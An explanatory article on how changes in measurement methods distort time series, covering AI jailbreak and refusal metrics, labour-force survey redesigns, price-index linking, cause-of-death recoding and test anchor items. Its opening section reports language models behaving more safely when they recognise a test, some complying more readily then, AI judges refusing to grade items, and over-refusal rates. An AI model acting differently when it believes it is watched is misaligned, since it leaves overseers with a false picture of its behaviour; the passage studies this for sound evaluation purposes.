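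Writing a safety standard into the judge's prompt is not enough to keep that standard constant. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that AI judges largely apply their own standard of safety, even when instructed to use a different one. Some judges also refuse to grade certain items. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a pinned snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to grade 34 of 800 items, so a person had to label them. If a team drops such items instead, its measured rate may change whenever the judge's safety filter changes.

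### Why a frozen judge can drift

A judge's error rates can change even when its weights and prompt are fixed, because those rates also depend on the answers it grades. A judge might have a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate on an old model's answers, but 20% and 2% on a new model's. The observed rate would then fall from 13.5% to 9.8%, as in the earlier example, even though the judge is the same.

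The most direct evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared the verdicts of four AI judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under five types of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. When the researchers sent harmful requests directly, the judge from HarmBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Its accuracy also varied with the attack.

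The title exaggerates how bad these judges are in ordinary use. People labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the judges' accuracy on all of a model's answers would probably be much higher. The selection doesn't weaken the finding that matters most for tracking safety over time, which is that the same judge's accuracy changed from one model to another.

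False alarms inflate success rates most for attacks that generate many answers, because one wrongly flagged answer is enough to count as a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

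Two judges can rank the same models in opposite orders. Chouldechova and colleagues point to results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which a rule-based judge scored attacks as succeeding 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. If Sonnet had replaced Haiku behind an alias, the rule-based judge would have shown a large decline in safety and the ChatGPT judge a large improvement.

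Li proposes regularly regrading a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. A change in the tested system can't affect those items, so a shift in their scores has to come from the judge. The method detected a switch between two Gemini judges in all 60 test runs. But a frozen judge will keep giving the old items the same scores even if it misreads the new model's answers. Rescoring stored responses doesn't reveal this error either, so people also have to label a sample of the new model's answers.

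### Answers that neither refuse nor comply

Refusal rates and attack success rates don't have to add up to 100%. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), a system called DrugAgent gave harmful help on 1.3% of harmful requests, explicitly refused 8.7%, and did neither on roughly 90%. A study that counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would have reported an attack success rate above 90%.

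Developers now train some models to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward equal to an answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. This favours answers that leave out the dangerous details and help with the rest. When the researchers asked for the exact electrical settings to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, the older o3 model gave them, while GPT-5 withheld the numbers and recommended safety standards and licensed professionals.

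GPT-5's answer opened with an apology, so a judge that looks for refusal phrases would count it as a refusal. A judge that looks for harmful detail would count it as safe. A crude judge that treats any engagement with the topic as compliance might count it as a successful attack. Moving from o3 to GPT-5 could therefore raise or lower a measured rate, depending on how the judge treats partial answers.

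The same problem affects over-refusal. *UpSafe°C* (2025) tested a safety method on harmless prompts that look dangerous. A model using the method fully refused 30.1% of them, compared with 39.9% for a model with standard safety fine-tuning. Counting partial refusals too, the rates were 39.8% and 40.9%, so almost all of the apparent advantage came from replacing full refusals with partial ones. Some of those partial refusals may still have been useful, which can't be seen from a score that labels each response only as refused or answered.

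Counting refusals by matching a list of phrases, as AI Watchman does, introduces errors when a model changes its wording. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) found that phrase matching and an AI classifier gave different refusal rates for the same responses.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model recognises that it is being tested, it may behave more safely than it would with a real user. The measured jailbreak rate would then underestimate the risk in ordinary use, even if every answer were graded correctly. If newer models recognise tests more often, the measured rate may fall over time even if their behaviour with real users does not improve.

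There is some evidence that newer models recognise tests more often. According to the post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 10% to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Work by the AI company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, as summarised by bharadwaj, found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates measured safety. Jailbreak studies may be especially affected, because the AI judges in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* rated harmful requests as the most test-like of its prompts.

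Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, and 79.8% of the time when its reasoning included a remark that the user was testing its safety. If these remarks caused the difference, an increase from 10% to 40% of responses containing them would raise the refusal rate from about 39% to 53%.

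That condition is far from certain. The researchers chose the 55 prompts because they produced the most remarks about testing, and a blatantly harmful prompt could cause both the remark and the refusal. They also inserted such remarks into the model's reasoning, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind made the model more compliant. Other experiments, on eight open-weight models, found only small changes in behaviour when researchers added or removed such remarks.

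An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that recognising a test can make a model behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that when researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. The experiment measured misaligned behaviour in general, so it doesn't show how much test recognition affects a jailbreak or refusal rate.

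Removing answers that mention a test won't reliably fix the bias. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to follow a harmless coding habit more often when a task looked like a test. After the researchers eliminated every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning, the model still followed the habit 7 percentage points more often in test-like tasks. In a smaller replication with another model, the gap was 65 points.

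The bias may also sometimes make a model look less safe. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that some models comply more readily with harmful requests when they detect a test, because the request seems to have no real consequences. If an update made such a model worse at recognising tests, its measured attack success rate could fall while its behaviour with real users stayed the same.

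## How do statistical agencies handle a redesigned survey?

When statistical agencies redesign an important survey, they try to run the old and new versions side by side for a while. The gap between the results shows how much the redesign changed the figures. If an agency can't afford an overlap, it can estimate the gap with a statistical model, but the estimate may include a real change as well as the effect of the redesign. Even an overlap can give a wrong estimate, as the US government found when it redesigned its unemployment survey in 1994.

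### Why a new survey gives different answers

Every survey has some bias, because certain people don't respond and others misunderstand the questions. If $\theta_t$ is the true number of unemployed people in month $t$, and $b$ is the bias of the survey method, then the survey measures

$$y_t = \theta_t + b + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is sampling error. The agency can't observe $b$, but as long as the method stays the same, the bias largely cancels when the agency compares two months. If a redesign changes the bias from $b_{\text{old}}$ to $b_{\text{new}}$, the series jumps by $b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}$ even if nobody has lost or found a job. This is the main reason agencies keep surveys unchanged for as long as they can.

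Statistical agencies can't keep a question's wording fixed forever, because the question can stop measuring the same thing even if it doesn't change. Until 1994, US interviewers asked anyone who appeared to be a homemaker whether they had spent most of the past week "keeping house or something else". The word "layoff" used to suggest a temporary break from a job, but by the late 1980s most people used it for a permanent dismissal.

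A redesign is easy to handle if it changes only how the agency classifies or processes answers, because the agency can run the stored answers through both methods and compare the results. But new questions, or a switch from home visits to phone calls, can change the answers themselves, so the agency has to collect new data.

In 2005, the Netherlands switched to a new crime survey without an overlap, because there was no money to run the old and new surveys in parallel. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistical agency, had measured crime through face-to-face interviews until budget cuts ended that survey. The replacement used a new questionnaire, and many of the interviews were by phone. The number of offences people reported rose sharply, at a time when the interior ministry was trying to bring crime down. The agency then had to work out how much of the increase was real.

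### Running both surveys at once

In a full parallel run, the agency draws one random sample and randomly assigns each household to the old or the new survey. The estimated shift is the difference between the two averages:

$$\hat d = \bar y_{\text{new}} - \bar y_{\text{old}}, \qquad SE(\hat d) = \sqrt{SE_{\text{new}}^2 + SE_{\text{old}}^2}$$

The standard error formula assumes that the two halves are independent. Random assignment means they differ only by chance and in how the agency surveys them. A recession that starts during the run affects both halves equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them.

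Running both surveys for a while also leaves the agency with usable data if the new one turns out badly. The Dutch crime survey of 2005 replaced a separate police survey too, but in that case the two overlapped, with about 52,500 people answering the old survey and 5,500 the new one. *Quality procedures for survey transitions* (Van den Brakel, Smith and Compton, 2008) reports that the redesign changed measured satisfaction with the police by about 10%. This was one reason the interior ministry kept the old survey going in 2006.

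An agency shouldn't adjust the new survey during the run, because the measured shift would apply to a version no longer in use. It should also decide in advance whether it needs to know the total shift or the effect of each change. Testing new questions and new interviewing methods separately requires splitting the sample into more groups, which makes the estimate of the total shift less precise.

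The biggest drawback of running the old and new surveys side by side is cost. *Measuring discontinuities due to survey process redesigns* (Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam, 2017) describes plans for a redesign of the Australian labour force survey. The initial aim was an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5% shift in the number of unemployed people, which would have meant running both surveys at full size for 18 months.

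### Estimating the shift without an overlap

If there is only one series, with the old method before some date and the new method after it, the agency can fit a state-space model. This kind of model splits a series into parts that the agency can't observe separately:

$$y_t = L_t + S_t + \beta\,\delta_t + e_t$$

Here $L_t$ is the trend, $S_t$ is the seasonal effect and $e_t$ is random error. The indicator $\delta_t$ is 0 before the redesign and 1 afterwards, so $\beta$ is the shift. *Intervention analysis with state-space models to estimate discontinuities* (Van den Brakel and Roels, 2009) applied this method to redesigned surveys. Statisticians had earlier used it to estimate how a seat belt law affected British road casualties.

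The model can separate the trend from the shift only because it restricts how the trend moves. A common version is

$$L_t = L_{t-1} + R_{t-1}, \qquad R_t = R_{t-1} + \eta_t$$

where $R_t$ is the slope and $\eta_t$ is a small random change in it. The trend can bend gradually, but it can't jump. If the series jumps in the month of the redesign, the model therefore assigns most of the jump to $\beta$. This is correct only if no real jump happened at the same time.

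Suppose unemployment has been steady at 400,000, and a new survey that counts 50,000 more people as unemployed starts in the same month that a recession puts 30,000 people out of work. The first new figure is 480,000, and if unemployment then stays level, the model will estimate a shift of about 80,000. The agency will subtract that shift and report that unemployment is still 400,000, missing the recession. If unemployment had instead fallen by 50,000 that month, the series would have stayed flat, and the agency would have concluded that the new survey had no effect and unemployment had not changed. A parallel run during the recession would have shown 430,000 on the old survey and 480,000 on the new one, which gives the correct shift of 50,000.

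A related series can help. If the number of people registered at employment offices also jumps, part of the jump in the survey is probably real. But registrations can change for their own reasons, such as new rules on benefits. Statistics Netherlands tried adding registrations to its model for a 2010 redesign, but for that reason decided not to use them in the official figures.

The model also needs more than one month of new data to distinguish the shift from random error. In simulations for the Australian survey, the estimate took about a year to settle.

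### Smaller overlaps and gradual changeovers

A small parallel run can give the model a starting estimate, which it refines as new data arrive. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam simulated this for the Australian survey. They aimed for a standard error of 0.9% of the number of unemployed people, the precision needed to detect a shift of 2.5%. The old survey continued at full size in every parallel run.

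| Size of new survey during overlap | Length of overlap | Standard error from overlap alone | Further months needed to reach 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | – | – | Never (levels off at about 1.2%) |
| 20% of normal | 18 months | 2.79% | 18 |
| 50% of normal | 12 months | 1.98% | 12 |
| 50% of normal | 18 months | 1.38% | 9 |

The model couldn't reach the target alone, but it eventually did with even the smallest overlap. The agency would still have had to revise its early estimates of the shift, by an expected 5.8% with the smallest overlap and 2.7% with the largest.

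An agency can also introduce the new method gradually. When Australia's statistical agency moved its interviewers from paper to computers, it started with a randomly chosen 10% in October 2003, then raised the share to 40% in February 2004, 70% in June and 100% in August. This limited the effect on the published figures and left time to respond to problems. But people interviewed by the same person tend to give more similar results, so assigning the method by interviewer yields less information than assigning it to the same number of households individually.

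Sometimes a gradual changeover is the only practical way to overlap the old and new methods. The UK's International Passenger Survey moved from paper to tablets in 2017 and 2018. Running both in parallel wasn't possible for operational reasons, so the survey introduced tablets at one group of locations after another (Smith et al., 2024, *Estimation of discontinuities from the introduction of tablet-based data collection*). The locations still using paper could then serve as a comparison, as long as passenger numbers and habits were changing in the same way at both sets of locations.

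### Three redesigns of the Dutch labour survey

The Dutch Labour Force Survey has gone through three major redesigns since 2010, and the agency overlapped the old and new designs each time. The survey uses a rotating panel, in which new households keep replacing those that leave. Since October 1999, the agency has interviewed each household five times, three months apart. Each month's sample therefore combines five groups, or waves, from households on their first interview to households on their fifth.

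Even in the same month, later waves of interviews consistently produce lower unemployment estimates than the first wave, partly because some households drop out and partly because the agency conducts the later interviews differently. Statistics Netherlands treats the first wave as the most reliable and uses a state-space model to adjust the others to its level. An error in the first wave would therefore affect the whole series, so the agency spent most of its money for overlaps on that wave.

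| Redesign | Main change | Overlap in first wave | Shift in number of unemployed (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Phone interviews replace many home visits | 6 months | +55,000 (17,000) |
| 2012 | Web questionnaire first, then phone or home visit | 6 months | Close to zero |
| 2021 | Sample of individuals instead of households, new questionnaire and fieldwork | 9 months | +108,000 (15,000) |

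In the 2010 overlap, 19,150 households completed the old survey and 16,906 the new one. The monthly differences ranged from 1,000 in March to 110,000 in June, but each had a standard error of about 40,000, and the six varied no more than chance would explain. A one-month overlap could easily have suggested that the redesign had no effect, or that its effect was twice the estimate.

Van den Brakel and Krieg (2015), in *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities*, compared several ways to use the 2010 results. The state-space model without the overlap put the shift at 36,000, with a standard error of 12,000. Combining the two sources gave 43,000, with a standard error of 10,000. A simple average that gives each estimate a weight of $1/SE^2$ comes to almost the same:

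$$\frac{36{,}000/12{,}000^2 + 55{,}000/17{,}000^2}{1/12{,}000^2 + 1/17{,}000^2} \approx 42{,}000$$

The agency instead used the 55,000 from the overlap and treated it as exact. Van den Brakel and Krieg explain that this gave the smoothest transition, and that labour market experts saw no reason for the downward trend in unemployment to reverse. This choice put average unemployment over the last year of the study at 434,000, compared with 452,000 using the model alone. A smooth transition reassures users, but it isn't strong evidence that the level is right. Treating the shift as exact also left its standard error of 17,000 out of the published uncertainty.

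Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam report a fall of 2,000 from the 2012 redesign and mention an overlap only in the first wave. Van den Brakel (2022), in *Monthly Labour Force Figures during the 2021 Redesign*, describes a small increase instead and says the second wave also had an overlap. The shift is so small that the disagreement has little effect on the series.

The 2021 redesign of the Dutch Labour Force Survey was a hard test of the assumption about real jumps. EU rules required a new survey, and *Labour Force Survey redesigned in 2021* (Statistics Netherlands, or CBS, 2020) says the new questions also suited self-employed and flexible workers better. The agency had planned a three-month overlap between the old and new surveys at the end of 2020. In *Transition plan for the redesign of the Dutch Labour Force Survey*, van den Brakel and Das (2020) warned that if a changeover without enough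 overlap coincided with a turning point in the labour market, the model would attribute part of the real change to the redesign. By then the pandemic had already caused a sudden rise in unemployment, and more turning points seemed likely.

The pandemic had also stopped home visits, which was itself a break in the series. *Estimating monthly labour force figures during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Netherlands* (2021) discusses ways to handle both problems at once. To estimate the effect of losing home visits, the agency recalculated its first-wave figures back to 2012 using only web and phone responses. It then used the usual difference between these and the full figures as a correction. It also temporarily let the model's trend move faster so that it could follow the real rise in unemployment.

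For the redesign, the agency kept the old first-wave survey running for another six months, until June 2021. The original three months alone would have given an estimated shift of about 92,000, with a standard error of roughly 22,000. All nine months gave 108,000, with a standard error of 15,000. The new survey raised the measured number of unemployed people by about a third, from roughly 300,000 to 400,000, and the number of employed people by less than 2%. The overlap compared only the complete old and new surveys, so the agency can't tell from it whether the questions, the sample or the fieldwork caused the increase.

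The agency used the model to estimate the shifts for the other four waves, which had no overlap. By the end of 2021, the estimate for the second wave had settled near 100,000, close to the figure from the first wave's overlap. Van den Brakel notes that the model's estimates were unstable in the months just after each wave switched.

### The US overlap that gave the wrong answer

The US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which covers about 60,000 households a month. In January 1994, the survey adopted a new questionnaire and moved from mostly paper forms to computers. To prepare, the government had tried the new method on a separate sample of 12,000 households a month from July 1992 to December 1993. From this parallel survey, it predicted that the redesign would raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.5 percentage points, a large increase relative to the 1993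 rate of 6.8%.

When the CPS adopted the new method in January 1994, the parallel survey switched to the old one and continued until May. The parallel survey still showed the higher unemployment rate, although the CPS should have shown it if the new method were the cause. Something about the parallel survey was raising its measured rate with either method.

Let $m$ be the effect of the new method and $p$ the effect of being in the parallel survey. Before the swap, the parallel survey used the new method, so its rate differed from the CPS rate by

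$$\text{parallel} - \text{CPS} = p + m$$

After the swap, the CPS used the new method, so the difference was

$$\text{parallel} - \text{CPS} = p - m$$

Half the difference between these two gaps is $m$, and half their sum is $p$. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, estimated $m$ at 0.079 points, with a standard error of 0.076, and $p$ at 0.41 points. These estimates imply that the parallel survey's rate was about 0.49 points higher before the swap and 0.33 points higher after it. The original prediction had attributed the whole first gap to the new method. Subtracting 0.5 points from the 1994 figures to compare them with earlier years would therefore have made unemployment look about 0.4 points too low.

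The likely causes were ordinary differences in how the parallel survey was run. It had its own supervisors, and its interviewers had fewer households each, so they had more time to follow up with people who didn't respond at first. Its sample was designed for the national crime survey rather than split randomly from the CPS sample. Polivka and Miller also mention that people may have behaved differently because they knew they were part of an experiment.

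Their correction itself assumes that each method worked the same way before and after the swap, which the data from the two surveys alone can't prove. Most of the parallel survey's field interviewers in 1994 were new to the old method, and if they applied it in a way that raised measured unemployment, the original prediction could still have been right. But a separate analysis, based on payroll data and unemployment insurance claims, also found an effect of about 0.08 points. The agreement between two quite different methods makes the smaller figure much more credible.

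The redesign barely changed the total, but it did change some of the more detailed figures. It raised the measured unemployment rate of men aged 65 or older by 69%, probably because the new survey asked retired people directly whether they wanted a job. It also raised the share of unemployed people classified as returning to the job market by 7.8 percentage points, from 24.6% in 1993, while the shares in other categories fell.

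### What agencies publish after a break

Once an agency has estimated a shift, it can revise the old figures to match the new survey, adjust the new figures to match the old one, or leave both alone and mark the break.

Revising past figures, or backcasting, gives users one long series at the level of the new and presumably better survey. But an overlap measures the shift in only one period, so the agency has to assume how large it would have been in others. Suppose that during the overlap the old survey gives a rate of 20% and the new one gives 26%. The agency could add 6 points to every earlier figure, or multiply each by 1.3, as agencies often do when linking price indexes. For percentages, it could also make the adjustment proportional to $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the old rate, so that it shrinks near 0% and 100%.

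| Old figure | Add 6 points | Multiply by 1.3 | Proportional to $r(1-r)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 90% | 96% | 117% | 93.4% |

All three methods give the same results for the overlap period but can differ widely outside it. Backcasting is therefore safest over short periods in which the rate and the population haven't changed much. Repeating the overlap can show whether the shift is stable. After another redesign of the Dutch crime survey in 2008, Statistics Netherlands kept interviewing about 6,000 people a year with the old design until 2012, alongside about 19,000 with the new one.

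Adjusting the new figures to the old level makes sense when users need continuity or the new survey is temporary. The agency did this with its crime figures for 2005 to 2007. It did the same with the labour survey after 2010 because it already planned another redesign for 2012. It published at the old level until the end of 2012, then moved to the level of the final design and revised the earlier figures to match, so users had one change of level to deal with instead of two. In 2021 it again published at the old level during the changeover, and moved to the new level in January 2022.

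If the shift is too uncertain, or unlikely to have been constant over the years, an agency can mark the break and publish its estimate of the shift at that date. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam call this a safe approach, but note that users must then build their own consistent series, even though the agency usually knows the data best.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics decided not to revise its official figures to account for the 1994 redesign. Polivka and Miller published adjustment factors so that researchers could make their own corrections. The bureau did reissue its figures for 1990 to 1993 to reflect newer population weights, which it could do by recalculating from answers it already had.

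## How are price indexes, death statistics and school tests linked across changes?

Price statisticians link an old product to its replacement by comparing their prices in a month when shops sold both. Health statisticians classify the same deaths under the old and new rules, and test designers reuse some questions from one test in the next. These methods usually cost less than running two full surveys in parallel, but each depends on an assumption that has failed in practice.

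### When a product disappears from the shops

A consumer price index measures how much more people pay for the same goods. Statistical agencies therefore pick specific products, such as one model of washing machine in one shop, and record their prices every month. Eventually the shop stops selling that model. If its replacement costs more, part of the difference may be inflation and part may be the price of a better machine.

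The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and five other international bodies publish a manual for compiling these indexes. The UN Statistical Commission endorsed it as an official standard in March 2020, according to the IMF's *Update of the Consumer Price Index Manual*. A draft chapter, the IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, explains the overlap method, which requires a month $t$ in which both products have a price. If $p_m$ is the price of the old product and $p_n$ the price of the new one, the price change from month $t-1$ to month $t+1$ is

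$$I = \frac{p_m^{t}}{p_m^{t-1}} \times \frac{p_n^{t+1}}{p_n^{t}}$$

Each fraction compares a product with itself. The Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Quality adjustment during calculation of the prices in the comparison period* gives an example with three months:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | ¥120 | ¥130 | – |
| Product B | – | ¥160 | ¥165 |

Product A's price rose by 8.3%, from ¥120 to ¥130, and then product B's rose by 3.1%, from ¥160 to ¥165, which makes a total rise of 11.7%. Comparing ¥120 directly with ¥165 would have given 37.5%. The bureau divides ¥130 by ¥160 to get a link coefficient of 0.8125, then multiplies product B's later prices by it. The ¥165 becomes ¥134.06, an estimate of what product A would have cost in month 3.

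The method assumes that the price gap in the overlap month equals the gap in quality. If shoppers can choose between the two products and some pay ¥30 more for B, B is presumably worth ¥30 more to them. The IMF lists several reasons this might be wrong. Shoppers may not know about the cheaper product, the seller may charge different groups different prices, or the cheaper product may be in short supply. A manufacturer may also improve a product without raising its price, and the overlap method would then miss the improvement.

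The index depends heavily on the choice of overlap month. Suppose the shop had cut product A to ¥100 in month 2 to clear its stock. The link coefficient would fall to 0.625, and the adjusted price in month 3 would be ¥103. The index would show prices falling by 14% over the two months, even though the sale has ended and B costs ¥165. It would also stay too low afterwards, because the agency applies the same coefficient to all of B's later prices. The IMF therefore recommends replacing a product before it reaches the end of its life, but price collectors tend to keep a product until it disappears.

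### When there is no overlap price

Often nobody recorded the new product's price while the old one was still on sale, but agencies can estimate it from similar products. Eurostat's *HICP recommendation on bridged overlap* (2021), which covers the EU's harmonised price index, gives an example in which a product costs 50 in its last month and its replacement costs 58 a month later. Over the same month, the average price of three similar products rises by 9.92%. If the replacement's price rose at the same rate, it would have cost 58/1.0992, or about 52.8, a month earlier. The agency therefore treats the new product as about 5.5% better than the old one and counts the rest of the 16% price difference as inflation.

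An agency could also attribute the whole difference to quality, or none of it:

| Treatment of the 16% difference | Part due to quality | Price rise for this product | Rise in the index for all four products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from similar products | 5.5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| All quality | 16% | 0% | 7.4% |
| All price | 0% | 16% | 11.4% |

So the same prices can produce three quite different inflation rates. The IMF advises against treating the whole price difference as a difference in quality, because this pushes the index towards no change. Comparing the two prices directly is correct if the products are equally good, so someone has to check that they are.

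Estimates from similar products go wrong when the old product's last price is a clearance price or the new one's first price is unusually high. Eurostat says the resulting bias is usually downward, and that it is small in one month but can be extreme over a long period. It cites a study of beer prices at two German online supermarkets, where this method gave an even lower index than attributing every price difference to quality.

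### How repeated linking makes an index drift

Suppose a shop introduces a new shirt each season at €40 and cuts its price to €20 at the end of the season, when the next shirt is already on sale for €40. The overlap method treats the new shirt as twice as good as the old one, so the index halves each season and falls to one eighth of its starting level after three seasons. Shoppers still pay €40 for a new shirt, though, and the shirts may be no better than before.

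An index can also drift when the products stay the same. Suppose two products each cost €1, and the price of one doubles for a month and then returns to €1. The average of the two month-to-month price ratios is 1.5 in the first month and 0.75 in the next. Multiplying these averages gives 1.125, so the index shows inflation of 12.5% even though both prices are back to €1. The geometric mean, which the IMF recommends for small groups of products, avoids this error because $\sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{1/2} = 1$.

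The problem returns when agencies weight products by how much people buy, because shoppers stock up during sales and buy less afterwards. Diewert (2021) warns that chained indexes based on supermarket scanner data typically show implausibly large trends when prices and quantities fluctuate strongly. Fox, Levell and O'Connell (2023) call this chain drift, and suggest multilateral indexes, which compare many periods at once instead of multiplying together the changes between neighbouring ones. With these indexes, each new month of data changes the results for earlier months, so an agency that doesn't revise its published figures has to splice the new results onto the old. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, still describe chain drift as one of the two main problems with scanner data.

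An agency can check a chained price index for drift by comparing the first and last prices of products that were on sale throughout a long period. If the chained index for those products shows a very different price change, the links probably introduced the error.

### Coding the same deaths twice

US death certificates often list several conditions, and coders use international rules to choose the underlying cause of death. In 1999, the US replaced the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) with the tenth (ICD-10). The number of categories grew from about 5,000 to 8,000, and some of the rules for choosing between conditions changed.

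To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, or 80% of that year's total, and coded them under ICD-10 as well as ICD-9. These certificates formed a bridge sample, a set of cases measured with both the old and the new instrument. For each cause $i$, the researchers calculated a comparability ratio:

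$$C_i = \frac{\text{deaths from cause } i \text{ under ICD-10}}{\text{deaths from cause } i \text{ under ICD-9}}$$

For influenza and pneumonia, the ratio was 0.6982. Pneumonia often follows another illness, such as a stroke, and ICD-10 more often attributes such deaths to the other illness. The change had a large effect on the published figures:

| Influenza and pneumonia | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 1998, under ICD-9 | 91,871 |
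| 1998, multiplied by 0.6982 | 64,144 |
| 1999, under ICD-10 (preliminary) | 63,686 |

The figure falls 30.7% from the first row to the last, but only 0.7% after the adjustment, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the new rules.

Alzheimer's disease moved in the opposite direction, with a ratio of 1.5536. Under ICD-9, coders put phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" in a separate category, presenile dementia, while ICD-10 counts any mention of Alzheimer's. Recoding the same year's deaths under ICD-10 moved Alzheimer's from outside the ten leading causes to eighth place.

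### When a comparability ratio goes out of date

A comparability ratio from one year applies to another only if doctors describe deaths in much the same way in both. For Alzheimer's, doctors' descriptions had already changed too much by the time the US started using the ratio.

| Deaths under ICD-9 | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 21,397 | 22,725 |
| Presenile dementia | 11,877 | 15,672 |

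ICD-10 moves nearly all the presenile dementia deaths into the Alzheimer's category. Adding the two categories gives a ratio of about 1.69 for 1998, and Anderson and colleagues thought the 1999 ratio might be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. Adding the categories gives about 38,400 deaths for 1998, while applying the 1996 ratio gives about 35,300. The adjusted series would therefore have shown a rise of about 9% in 1999 even if deaths had stayed level.

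A ratio may also not apply to every group of people, because it measures only the net change. The cancer total barely changed, with a ratio of 1.0068, even though many deaths moved between cancer and pneumonia, HIV and other causes. If older people's certificates list pneumonia alongside cancer more often than younger people's do, the two groups will have different ratios. The US health agency CDC cautions that the published ratios may not suit figures for a particular age, race or sex.

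The ratio from coding the same certificates twice also reflects how an agency implements the new rules, including its mistakes. The ratio for bacterial infections in newborns was 0.9144, mainly because of errors in the new coding software. Once the agency fixed the errors, that ratio would no longer apply. For motor vehicle accidents, the ratio was 0.8527 because ICD-10 required the certificate to state that the vehicle had a motor. The US then decided that an accident on a road or highway was enough to count as a motor vehicle accident, which raised the ratio to 0.9754.

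The bridge sample wasn't random either, because the software rejected about a fifth of the year's certificates and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time for the report. The rejected certificates included many rare causes of death and complications of surgery. Anderson and colleagues left out ratios for causes that the sample covered poorly, and called the others preliminary.

### Anchor items and linking error

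Test designers replace questions that have become dated or public, but they usually keep some old ones, called anchor items, in each new version. If pupils do as well as before on the anchor items but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder. If they do worse on the anchor items too, the designers conclude that the pupils' skills have declined.

In a simple statistical model, a pupil with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

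$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the designers analyse the new test separately, its zero point may differ from the old one. Suppose there are $k$ anchor items, and item $j$ has difficulty $b_j$ on the old scale and $b'_j$ on the new one. The designers can put the new results on the old scale by adding

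$$c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(b_j-b'_j)$$

If every anchor item kept the same difficulty, these differences would be equal apart from sampling error. But an item may become easier because schools now teach the topic, or harder because a word has gone out of use. The resulting uncertainty in $c$ is called linking error. If the differences have a standard deviation of $s$ and the items change independently, the linking error is about $s/\sqrt{k}$.

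With 25 anchor items and a standard deviation of 0.3, the linking error is 0.06. For a question that half the pupils answer correctly, that is about 1.5 percentage points. Adding anchor items reduces this error, but testing more pupils doesn't remove it, because they would all answer the same 25 questions.

The formula can't detect a change that makes all the anchor items harder at once. The differences would still be similar to one another, so the estimated linking error would be small, and the designers would wrongly conclude that pupils had become less able.

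### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. Its reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell sharply between 1984 and 1986. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 13-year-olds had improved slightly, which made a general decline in reading harder to believe. The falls were apparently the first abnormal result in NAEP's 18-year history, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988). Officials delayed publication, and the report they eventually released did not compare the results with earlier years.

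NAEP had changed several things at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) describes a new definition of which pupils belonged to each age group, and a move from testing at three points in the school year to testing in a single period in spring. The assessment also covered four subjects. Reading questions carried over from 1984 appeared in a different order, next to different material and with different time limits. These changes may have made the questions harder to answer, even though the wording was the same.

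In June 1988, an expert panel blamed the declines in the 1986 NAEP scores on changes in the test's design and administration. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued that the declines were real (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). The panel knew what had changed in the test, but the 1986 scores alone couldn't show how much of the decline came from those changes and how much was real.

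NAEP therefore ran an experiment during its 1988 assessment. It gave the 1984 version of the reading test to one group of pupils and the 1986 version to a comparable group. As in a parallel run of two surveys, any difference between the groups' results had to come from the test. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) traced the anomaly largely to changes in the order, surroundings and timing of the questions. Test designers therefore have to keep both an anchor item's wording and the conditions in which pupils answer it the same.

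### The 2004 bridge study

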